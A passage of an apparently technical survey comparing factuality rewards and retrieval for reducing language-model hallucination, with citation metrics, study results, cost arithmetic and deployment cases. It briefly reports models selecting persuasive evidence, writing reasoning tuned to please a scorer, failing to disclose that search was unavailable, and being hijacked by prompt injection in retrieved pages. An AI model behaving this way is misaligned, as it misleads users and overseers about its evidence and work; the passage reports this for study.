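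A quote can also be accurate but misleading. Suppose a page reports that a drug worked in one small trial and failed in three large ones. A model could answer that the drug works and quote only the sentence about the small trial. GopherCite's reward model, like its raters, is given only the quote, so it can't penalize the model for leaving out the other trials. Nakano and colleagues warn that this kind of training rewards models for selecting evidence that raters will find convincing. They suggest training models to look for evidence both for and against a claim. They also worry that citations make answers look authoritative and lead users to trust the answers too much.

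A supporting quote doesn't show how the model reached its answer. GopherCite writes the answer first and the quote second, so it could answer from parametric knowledge and then find a passage that agrees. Menick and colleagues say they don't try to ensure that the quote reflects the model's actual reason for its answer.

### Citation recall and precision

An answer can have citations that don't support it, or claims that nothing supports. ALCE, a 2023 benchmark for answers with citations, measures the two problems separately.

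*Citation recall* is the share of sentences that their cited passages, taken together, fully support. A sentence without a citation counts as unsupported. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that are useful. A citation is useful if the cited passages together fully support the sentence, and either this passage supports it alone or the others wouldn't be enough without it.

Suppose a model has three passages about Yo-Yo Ma. Passage A gives his place and year of birth, passage B says that he studied at Harvard, and passage C says that he plays the cello. The model writes three sentences:

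| Sentence | Citations | Fully supported? | Useful citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma was born in Paris in 1955. | A, B | Yes, by A alone | A |
| He plays the cello and studied at Harvard. | B, C | Yes, by both together | B, C |
| He has won several Grammy awards. | C | No | None |

Two of the three sentences are supported, so recall is 67%. Three of the five citations are useful, so precision is 60%. Removing the unnecessary citation from the first sentence would raise precision to 75% without changing recall.

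Ma has won several Grammy awards, so the third sentence is true even though it lowers both scores. Citation scores measure faithfulness to the cited passages, not factuality.

Public search assistants have done poorly on such measures. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang audited four of them in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). Citations fully supported only about half of the sentences, and about a quarter of the citations did not support their sentences. Those products have since changed or disappeared, but the legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested in 2024 made similar mistakes.

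### Learning to search from the final answer

WebGPT learned to browse by imitating people. Search-R1, a 2025 method by Jin and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning and needs no demonstrations of searching. The model writes reasoning and a search query, receives the retrieved passages, and repeats this until it gives an answer. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise, so the model learns which searches help only from whether its final answers match.

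*Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) lists results for a 7-billion-parameter model on seven sets of short questions, with a copy of Wikipedia as the source. Search-R1 averaged 43.1% correct, compared with 30.4% for a standard system that searched once and 27.6% for a model trained by reinforcement learning without search.

A reward for the final answer does not depend on how the policy reached it. On the earlier question about the first film by the creator of *The Sopranos*, one policy might work out the answer from the pages it retrieves, while another makes the same searches but guesses correctly from memory without using the pages. Both get a reward of 1, so training reinforces both ways of answering equally.

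Zhou and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether Search-R1's reasoning after each search was faithful to the retrieved passages. The judge marked reasoning down if it ignored or contradicted the passages or added unsupported claims. It rated 68.5% of the reasoning as faithful on Natural Questions, but only 56.4% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

A policy can have this problem without being less accurate. Another version of Search-R1 also rewarded the policy for using the right format. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, its average accuracy was 43.6%, slightly above the original's 43.1%, but its average faithfulness score was 0.363, compared with the original's 0.608. This policy often started its next search without writing anything about the passages it had just received. It may still have used them without mentioning them, but a user can't tell from its reasoning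 whether it did.

### Rewarding faithful reasoning

Zhou and colleagues' method, VERITAS, adds two small terms to Search-R1's reward:

reward = correct answer + 0.05 · (reasoning faithful to the retrieved passages) + 0.02 · (answer appears in the reasoning)

A separate reward model scores the first added term. Zhou and colleagues made it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 14B on 24,000 judgments by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One of the researchers labelled 100 test examples by hand, and the reward model's judgments matched 91 of the labels. The same reward model produced the scores for the main comparison.

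| Questions | Faithfulness: Search-R1 / VERITAS | Correct answers: Search-R1 / VERITAS |
|---|---|---|
| General (three datasets) | 0.734 / 0.853 | 52.4% / 53.2% |
| Requiring several facts (four datasets) | 0.514 / 0.572 | 36.1% / 38.0% |
| 2Wiki, one of those four | 0.349 / 0.356 | 38.1% / 41.9% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that more faithful reasoning leads to more correct answers, but the results on individual datasets don't clearly support this. On 2Wiki, accuracy rose by almost 4 points while faithfulness barely changed. On Natural Questions, faithfulness rose from 0.762 to 0.929 while accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. The extra reward may help in some other way, or the accuracy gains may be partly due to chance.

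The timing of the extra reward also matters. VERITAS rewards only correct answers for one pass through the data, then phases in the faithfulness terms. In a version with only the first added term, applying it from the start raised average faithfulness from 0.697 to 0.766 but lowered accuracy from 44.7% to 43.3%. On 2Wiki, it raised faithfulness from 0.354 to 0.595 and slightly improved accuracy. The training schedule therefore at least partly explains why the 2Wiki gain in the table is small.

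In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train only the model's use of search results and leave the search itself fixed. Their method, CRAFT, has the model write a plan, list the documents it will use, reason from them and give an answer. The model earns rewards for using the right format, answering correctly and citing the right documents. Its citation list scores 1 if it matches the labelled list of supporting documents, 0.5 if it only overlaps with that list, and 0 otherwise.

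A larger language model then makes four checks:

- The reasoning follows the plan.
- The reasoning cites only documents on the list.
- The answer follows from the reasoning.
- The cited documents support the claims in the reasoning.

The share of checks passed is a fourth reward. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B on three sets of questions that require several facts. A response counts as faithful if the same judge finds it consistent overall.

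| | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: before training | 35.8% | 56.5% | 57.9% |
| Correct: trained without the judge's reward | 51.5% | 62.5% | 76.5% |
| Correct: full CRAFT | 53.1% | 64.1% | 78.2% |
| Faithful: before training | 58.5% | 83.3% | 76.9% |
| Faithful: trained without the judge's reward | 82.0% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| Faithful: full CRAFT | 83.9% | 96.3% | 96.8% |

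Most of the gain in faithfulness comes from the rewards that need no judge. The judge's reward added only 1.9 points on average across the response formats tested. Developers who have labels showing which documents contain the answer can therefore get most of the gain by comparing two lists, which takes much less compute than running a judge throughout training.

The large gains also partly reflect the difficulty of the four-part format. When Liu and colleagues asked for only reasoning and an answer, the untrained model was already faithful in 77% to 94% of cases, and full training added 1 to 7 points.

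On MuSiQue, full CRAFT's responses passed the faithfulness check far more often than their answers matched the key, so at least 31% of the responses must have passed the check with an answer that didn't match. Some of those answers were probably right but worded differently from the key. The rest show that a model can follow its documents consistently and still draw the wrong conclusion.

The judge also makes mistakes. Two people checked 500 of CRAFT's MuSiQue responses and agreed with it 93% of the time, averaged over the four checks. But the judge had passed 25 (23%) of the 108 responses whose claims they found unsupported by the documents.

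**Medical and legal evidence.** Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, trained models to diagnose heart conditions from hospital records and to answer questions from the US bar exam. A small entailment model compares the policy's reasoning with each section of the record and each retrieved document. Each comparison gets a score:

g = P(evidence supports the reasoning) − P(evidence contradicts it)

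The score furthest from zero becomes the grounding score, g, so support of 0.9 in one section overrides a contradiction of −0.8 in another. The total reward is 1 for the right format, up to 1 for correctness, and 1 + g for grounding. If the format is right, a wrong answer with fully supported reasoning gets 3, more than the 2 for a right answer whose reasoning the evidence fully contradicts.

The table compares models before and after this training. A correct prediction counts as "correct and supported" if g was above 0.5 and as a lucky guess if g was below −0.5. The last row shows the share of correct predictions that were supported.

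| | Diagnosis, Llama 3.2 3B | Bar exam, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | 37.0 → 54.5 (F1 over three diagnoses) | 57.3% → 60.7% correct |
| Correct and supported | 31.8% → 61.6% | 18.8% → 41.0% |
| Wrong and contradicted by the evidence | 11.6% → 2.4% | 10.3% → 6.0% |
| Lucky guesses | 6.2% → 3.4% | 12.8% → 4.3% |
| Right predictions that were supported | 72.5% → 87.5% | 32.8% → 67.6% |

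The bar exam test was small, with a margin of error of about 9 points on accuracy, so the gain in correct answers could be due to chance. The rise in supported answers was much larger. These are also the models that improved most. On diagnosis, the share of correct and supported predictions rose by 28 to 30 points for the two Llama models but by only 5 to 7 points for three Gemma models.

Tamo and colleagues trained three of the models on diagnosis with and without the grounding reward to isolate its effect. Rewarding only correctness and format gave Llama 3.2 3B an F1 of 57.5 and an average grounding score of 56.4 on a scale from −100 to 100. Adding the grounding reward raised its grounding score to 77.0 but lowered its F1 to 54.5, and the other two models lost about 3 and 5 points of F1. The models trained with all the rewards still beat the untrained models on both measures.

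The entailment model used in training also produced the table's grounding figures. When Tamo and colleagues rescored the diagnoses with a different entailment model, the share of predictions that were both correct and supported rose by 1 to 16 points across the five models, instead of 5 to 30. They attribute the smaller gains to the second entailment model's lack of medical training. Some of the original gain could also come from the policy learning to write reasoning that the first entailment model scores highly. Neither entailment model checks whether the evidence itself is right.

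## Choosing between a factuality reward, retrieval and both

Few experiments test a factuality reward and retrieval separately and together on the same questions. The most useful one tests TruthRL, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of questions for testing retrieval systems. They tested the models on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, with and without retrieved documents.

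The documents were up to 50 web pages per question for CRAG, and passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for the other sets. Every prompt included instructions to reason first and to say "I don't know" if uncertain. Llama 3.3 70B graded the answers. The table gives averages over the four sets, as percentages of all questions. In accuracy-only training, an abstention receives the same reward as an error.

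| System | Llama: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 |
| Untrained, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 |
| Accuracy-only training | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 |
| Accuracy-only training, with documents | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |
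| TruthRL, with documents | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |

### What training changed and what documents changed

In the closed-book setting, TruthRL mainly turned errors into abstentions. Llama gave 32.6 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and abstained 33.7 more times, while its right answers fell by 1.1. Qwen showed the same pattern, but its right answers fell by 4.1.

The trained models gave more right answers with documents, which raised Llama's score by 13.4 points and Qwen's by 19.0. Wrong answers changed by less than 2 points in either direction, so on balance the new right answers replaced abstentions.

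Retrieved documents helped the untrained models less reliably. Qwen's wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 46.5%, but Llama's rose slightly. The rise came from MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts. Llama's wrong answers on that set rose from 64.7% to 73.0%, and its abstentions fell from 24.8% to 14.5%. On the other three sets, its wrong answers fell from 49.2% to 47.7% on average. Llama may have attempted answers on MuSiQue even when the search found only one of the facts it needed.

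The trained model mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. Wei and colleagues looked separately at CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, even with documents. TruthRL abstained on 84.5% of them, while the model trained only for accuracy got nearly all of them wrong.

Training helps larger models less. On CRAG with documents, it cut wrong answers from 45.4% to 16.2% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, from 38.4% to 17.3% for the 7B version, and only from 27.1% to 18.2% for the 32B version. The 32B model made fewer mistakes before training, so training had fewer to remove.

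### Putting a price on wrong answers

Accuracy-only training with documents gives the most right answers, and TruthRL with documents gives far fewer wrong ones. To choose between them, a developer has to decide how bad a wrong answer is:

score = A − c · H

- A is the percentage of right answers.
- H is the percentage of wrong answers.
- c is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. Abstentions count as zero.

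The table applies this to Llama.

| System | c = 0 | c = 0.25 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with documents | 37.7 | 24.2 | 10.7 | −16.4 | −124.6 |
| Accuracy-only training, with documents | 52.2 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 4.5 | −90.9 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 25.9 | 20.8 | 10.5 | −30.5 |
| TruthRL, with documents | 44.4 | 39.7 | 35.0 | 25.6 | −12.0 |
| Declining every question | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

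The two best systems score the same when 52.2 − 47.7c = 44.4 − 18.8c, which gives c = 0.27. Below 0.27, accuracy-only training with documents scores highest. A c this low might suit a quiz game, or a tool whose users test every suggestion before relying on it. Between 0.27 and 2.36, TruthRL with documents scores highest, and above 2.36 it is better to decline every question. The corresponding limits for Qwen are 0.29 and 2.58.

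Despite the upper limit, a medical tool may still be right to answer some questions. TruthRL's reward corresponds to c = 1, so it trains a model to answer whenever its answer is more likely right than wrong. A developer who thinks c is 5 should train with a penalty of 5, so that the model answers only when it is more than 83% likely to be right.

The lower limit varies with the questions, from 0.18 on CRAG to 0.48 on HotpotQA. It also rises if abstaining does some harm of its own, for instance because the user then has to ask a colleague. If the harm per abstention is *a*, measured in right answers, the limit becomes about 0.27 + 1.27*a*. With *a* at 0.2, accuracy-only training is better up to *c* = 0.52.

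Some developers can use only one of the two methods. Training with TruthRL alone beats retrieval alone when c is above 0.20 for Llama, and above 0.60 for Qwen, which made better use of the documents. For both models, accuracy-only training without documents is worse than retrieval alone at any c.

Using a stronger model is another option. On the same four sets, apparently with documents, GPT-5 got 65.1% right and 28.3% wrong without this training. Llama 3.3 70B trained with TruthRL got 50.9% right and 21.0% wrong. GPT-5 scores higher unless c is above 1.9.

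Wei and colleagues don't say whether they trained separate models for the closed-book and open-book tests. If they did, part of the gain from documents could come from practice in reading them. They also used short questions with known answers, and the retests of other factuality methods give reason to repeat any such result before relying on it. The values of c are therefore most useful as an example of how developers can calculate c from their own measurements.

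### Fine-tuning as a substitute for retrieval

Before factuality rewards were common, the usual alternative to retrieval was fine-tuning a model on text that contained the missing facts. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia et al., 2023) compared the two using models with about 7 billion parameters. Retrieval did better, both for facts that were probably in the pretraining data and for new ones. The models learned new facts poorly from fine-tuning, though training on many different wordings of each fact helped.

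That experiment tested continued training on documents. Fine-tuning on correct answers to other questions can make a model less accurate. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on CRAG's reference answers, the share of questions it answered correctly without documents fell from 32.1% to 24.8%, and the share it answered wrongly rose from 53.1% to 75.2%. With documents, the fine-tuned model got more answers right than the original model (41.1% against 37.7%), but it also got more wrong, because it never abstained.

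A reward doesn't supply missing facts either. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with their binary reward, then tested it with instructions to guess whenever it was unsure. It got 20.6% of PopQA questions right, compared with 20.2% before training. The training left the model's knowledge essentially unchanged and taught it when not to answer.

### FAITH with and without its retrieval step

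Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, measured what retrieval adds to a model they had already trained for factuality. In the retrieval step, a second, separately trained model receives the first model's answer and three Wikipedia passages, and may correct the answer.

The table shows precision without and with this step. Precision here is the share of known questions that the system answers correctly. Dong and colleagues count a question as known if the model gets it right in at least one of six samples. They didn't train on WebQuestions.

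| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ-Open | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 83.0% → 84.2% | 80.3% → 80.6% | 58.0% → 58.1% | 67.3% → 68.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.0% → 87.2% | 83.7% → 81.4% | 46.6% → 48.1% | 55.5% → 58.0% |

The gains are small, and retrieval made Mistral worse on SciQ, a set of science questions. On TriviaQA, 87% of the corrections that Dong and colleagues counted turned a wrong answer into a right one, but on SciQ, harmful corrections were at least as common as helpful ones. The researchers suggest that the retrieved passages may have been poor.

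Retrieval can still be valuable after factuality training because it helps most with questions the model can't already answer. Neither of Dong and colleagues' measures captures this benefit. Precision covers only questions the model can already answer, and truthfulness adds credit for declining unknown questions but none for answering them correctly.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions. It gets 45 of those right and declines 10 of the 40 it doesn't know, so its truthfulness is 55%. If retrieval then lets it answer those 10 correctly, its right answers rise from 45 to 55, but its truthfulness falls to 45%. TruthRL avoids this problem by counting right, wrong and abstained answers separately, and its counts show a much larger benefit from documents.

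The studies also use retrieval differently. TruthRL's model reads the documents before it answers, while FAITH's corrector starts from an answer that may already be wrong. Nobody has compared the two designs on the same trained model, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the studies comes from the metric and how much from the design.

### Commercial models with and without web access

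OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* compare the same 2025 models with and without web access. They cover long answers about concepts and about specific things such as people and places (the two halves of LongFact), and biographies in the style of FActScore. The table gives the share of claims that were wrong, without and with browsing. The first model listed is the reasoning version of GPT-5.

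| Model | Concepts | Specific things | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |

Browsing helped most on biographies, where it removed about three quarters or more of the errors. Biographies contain many rare facts, which retrieval helps with most. On general concepts, o4-mini's error rate went up slightly with browsing.

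On biographies, gpt-5-thinking without browsing made fewer errors than o3 with browsing. Changes to a model can therefore reduce errors as much as web access can. But gpt-5-thinking differs from o3 in more than one way, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from a factuality reward, better pretraining or something else. The charts also don't show how many claims each model made, so a model could have lowered its error rate by making fewer claims. A browsing model may also have read the same pages that the grader used as evidence, which would make its answers look more accurate than they would to someone with better sources.

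Error rates were higher in ordinary use. In *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. For o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%.

OpenAI's newer system cards, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), instead report tests on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5, and Astra made substantially fewer than Sol. Neither card separates these results by web access, so the 2025 charts can't show how much browsing helps a 2026 model.

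### Seven practical differences

| | Reward, closed-book | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent facts | Need new training | Available once indexed | Available once indexed |
| Rare facts | Help only if the weights contain them | Available if the search finds them | The model can also abstain if the search fails |
| Private documents | Unsuitable | Suitable, with access controls | Suitable, with access controls |
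| Main cost | Before release | On every answer | At both stages |
| Extra delay | None from searching | Searching and reading | Searching and reading |
| Auditability | No sources to open | Links to passages | Links to passages |
| Bad sources | Can mislead the checker during training | Can mislead any answer | Can do both |

Abstention training works worse for outdated facts than for rare ones, because a model that learned a former office-holder's name may give it every time, without the variation that signals a guess. Wei and colleagues include the time of each question in the prompt, which at least lets a model notice that a question concerns events after its training. Retrieval addresses outdated facts directly, as long as someone keeps the index current.

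**Private documents.** A company that trained a model on its handbook would have to retrain it whenever the handbook changed, and couldn't easily control what each employee learned from the model. With retrieval, the search program can enforce access rights before the model reads anything.

**Cost.** Suppose a training run uses eight graphics processors for three days at $3 an hour each, which comes to $1,728. Suppose also that each answer needs one search, which costs half a cent and adds 10,000 input tokens at 20 cents per million. Retrieval then costs 0.7 cents per answer, so the training run costs as much as retrieval for about 247,000 answers. Wei and colleagues used eight processors, but the other numbers are illustrative and leave out staff time. A tool with a few hundred users may never produce that many answers, while an assistant with millions of users would do so within days.

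A single search adds little delay, but a model that writes its own queries has to wait for each result before choosing the next query. Four searches is about the average in the FACTS Search test. If each takes two seconds, they add eight seconds, which is acceptable in a research tool but irritating in a voice assistant. FAITH's full system needs a search and three model calls for every question: one to estimate whether the policy knows the answer, one to answer, and one to correct the answer.

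**Auditability.** Retrieval gives users passages to check, though these may not support the answer, as with the legal research tools. Users also need to know whether the model searched. OpenAI tested whether models disclose this by giving them tasks that normally call for a search while the search tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to leave out that it couldn't search.

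Anyone who can get a page retrieved can try to influence the model's answers. In a *prompt injection*, the page contains hidden instructions for the model. In OpenAI's tests of such attacks through search results and other tools, GPT-5.1 resisted 42% and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 91%. The security company Gray Swan tested a wider range of attacks on agents. An attacker with 15 attempts at each scenario would succeed at least once in an estimated 27.0% of scenarios against Sol and 8.5% against Astra.

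These tests concern instructions, but a page can also mislead a model by being wrong. A closed-book model avoids both risks when it answers, though it may repeat errors it learned in training.

### A decision procedure

The following steps apply to any system. Their results differ considerably in the three cases below.

1. Collect a few hundred real questions, including some that the system shouldn't be able to answer. Hold them back from training.
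2. Estimate c, and the cost of an abstention if it isn't negligible.
3. Have the untrained model answer each question 20 times without documents. If some of the answers are right, a reward has something to reinforce. If none are, training can only teach the model to decline.
4. Put the right document in the input by hand and test again. A large improvement means that retrieval is worth building. If the model still answers wrongly, better search won't help, and it needs training in how to read documents or a stronger model in its place.
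5. Build the more promising method first, and add the other only if it raises A − cH by enough to justify the cost.

If the result shows that training is needed, the grader needs testing too. When Wei and colleagues replaced their model grader with simple matching rules, the trained model declined to answer about 96% of CRAG questions and got the rest wrong. The rules probably rejected too many correct answers that were worded differently.

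### An offline assistant

A phone app that has to answer hikers' questions without a signal can't search the web, but it can retrieve documents stored on the phone. The TruthRL experiment used a fixed copy of Wikipedia for three of its four question sets, and such a copy needs no connection once stored. If the phone has room for first-aid guides and trail descriptions, the developer should include them, since providing documents increased the number of right answers more than any training without documents did.

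If there is no room for retrieval, the factuality reward is the only option. In the TruthRL experiment, closed-book training improved the score when c was above 0.03 for Llama and 0.08 for Qwen, a condition almost any app meets. But the trained assistant declines half to two thirds of hard questions, so it should say what the user could look up later.

The right penalty depends on the question. A wrong bird name does little harm, so c might be 0.5, but for a question about whether a plant is poisonous, c might be 20. These penalties give confidence thresholds of 33% and 95%, and a single fixed penalty can't set both. Training the model to state its confidence, as RLCR does, would let the app apply a different threshold to each kind of question.

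Training also has to stop before it damages other abilities. Chen, Asai and colleagues used a rule that is easy to copy: they stopped a run if the score on any of their ten general tests fell by more than 10%.

### A company document tool

For a tool that answers employees' questions about leave and expenses, the developer should start with retrieval, because the model wasn't trained on the company's documents. They should show each answer with the retrieved passage and its date, enforce access rights in the search program, and limit who can add documents to the index.

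Training is useful later if the tool answers even when its documents don't contain the answer. The training questions should come with retrieved passages, and for some questions the relevant passage should be removed so that the model practises declining to answer. The reward can be the same as TruthRL's, with the penalty set to c.

Suppose the tool answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before training, gets 16 wrong and declines 4. After training, it answers 76 correctly, gets 6 wrong and declines 18. Training has prevented ten wrong answers and lost four right ones, so it is an improvement if c, the harm of a wrong answer relative to the value of a right one, is above 0.4. If each declined question also takes up a little of the personnel department's time, equivalent to 0.2 of a right answer, the 14 extra abstentions offset 2.8 right answers and the threshold rises to 0.68. For questions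 about pay or legal rights, c is probably well above that.

Developers without the hardware for online training could try repeated rounds of DPO, sampling new answers before each round. In Wei and colleagues' test with documents, three rounds gave Llama as many right answers as TruthRL (44.3%) but more wrong ones (31.7% against 18.8%). A fourth round made the model worse, with 42.8% wrong, so developers need to test the model on the held-back questions after each round to decide when to stop.

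The developer should also compare answers with and without documents on general questions the model already handles well, such as how to write a spreadsheet formula. FAITH's results on SciQ show that retrieval can turn right answers into wrong ones. If that happens often in the developer's test, the tool should search only when a question is about the company.

### A long-form research writer

A system that writes reports of several pages needs both methods, because even a low error rate per claim produces errors in most reports. If 4.5% of claims are wrong, as in gpt-5-thinking's ordinary traffic, a report with 100 claims contains 4.5 errors on average. If the errors are independent, about 1% of such reports have no errors, compared with 37% at an error rate of 1%.

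Retrieval should supply the facts, with a separate search for each part of the report and a saved passage for each claim. Readers of long reports usually accept a delay, so the developer can also run an automatic checker on the finished draft. If the checker catches 70% of the errors, the error rate falls from 4.5% to 1.35%, and about a quarter of the reports have no errors left.

A developer who uses a binary reward should train on paragraphs or short sections, because a whole report would almost never be free of errors and earn a 1. GRPO learns nothing from a group of drafts that all get the same reward. At an error rate of 4.5% per claim, only about 8% of groups of eight drafts would contain both rewards if each draft had 100 claims, compared with 97% if each had ten.

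If a wrong claim does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the writer should include only claims that are at least 80% likely to be right. But a reward that counts all claims equally can't reflect that some matter far more than others. A person should open the source behind every figure and conclusion that a reader might act on.
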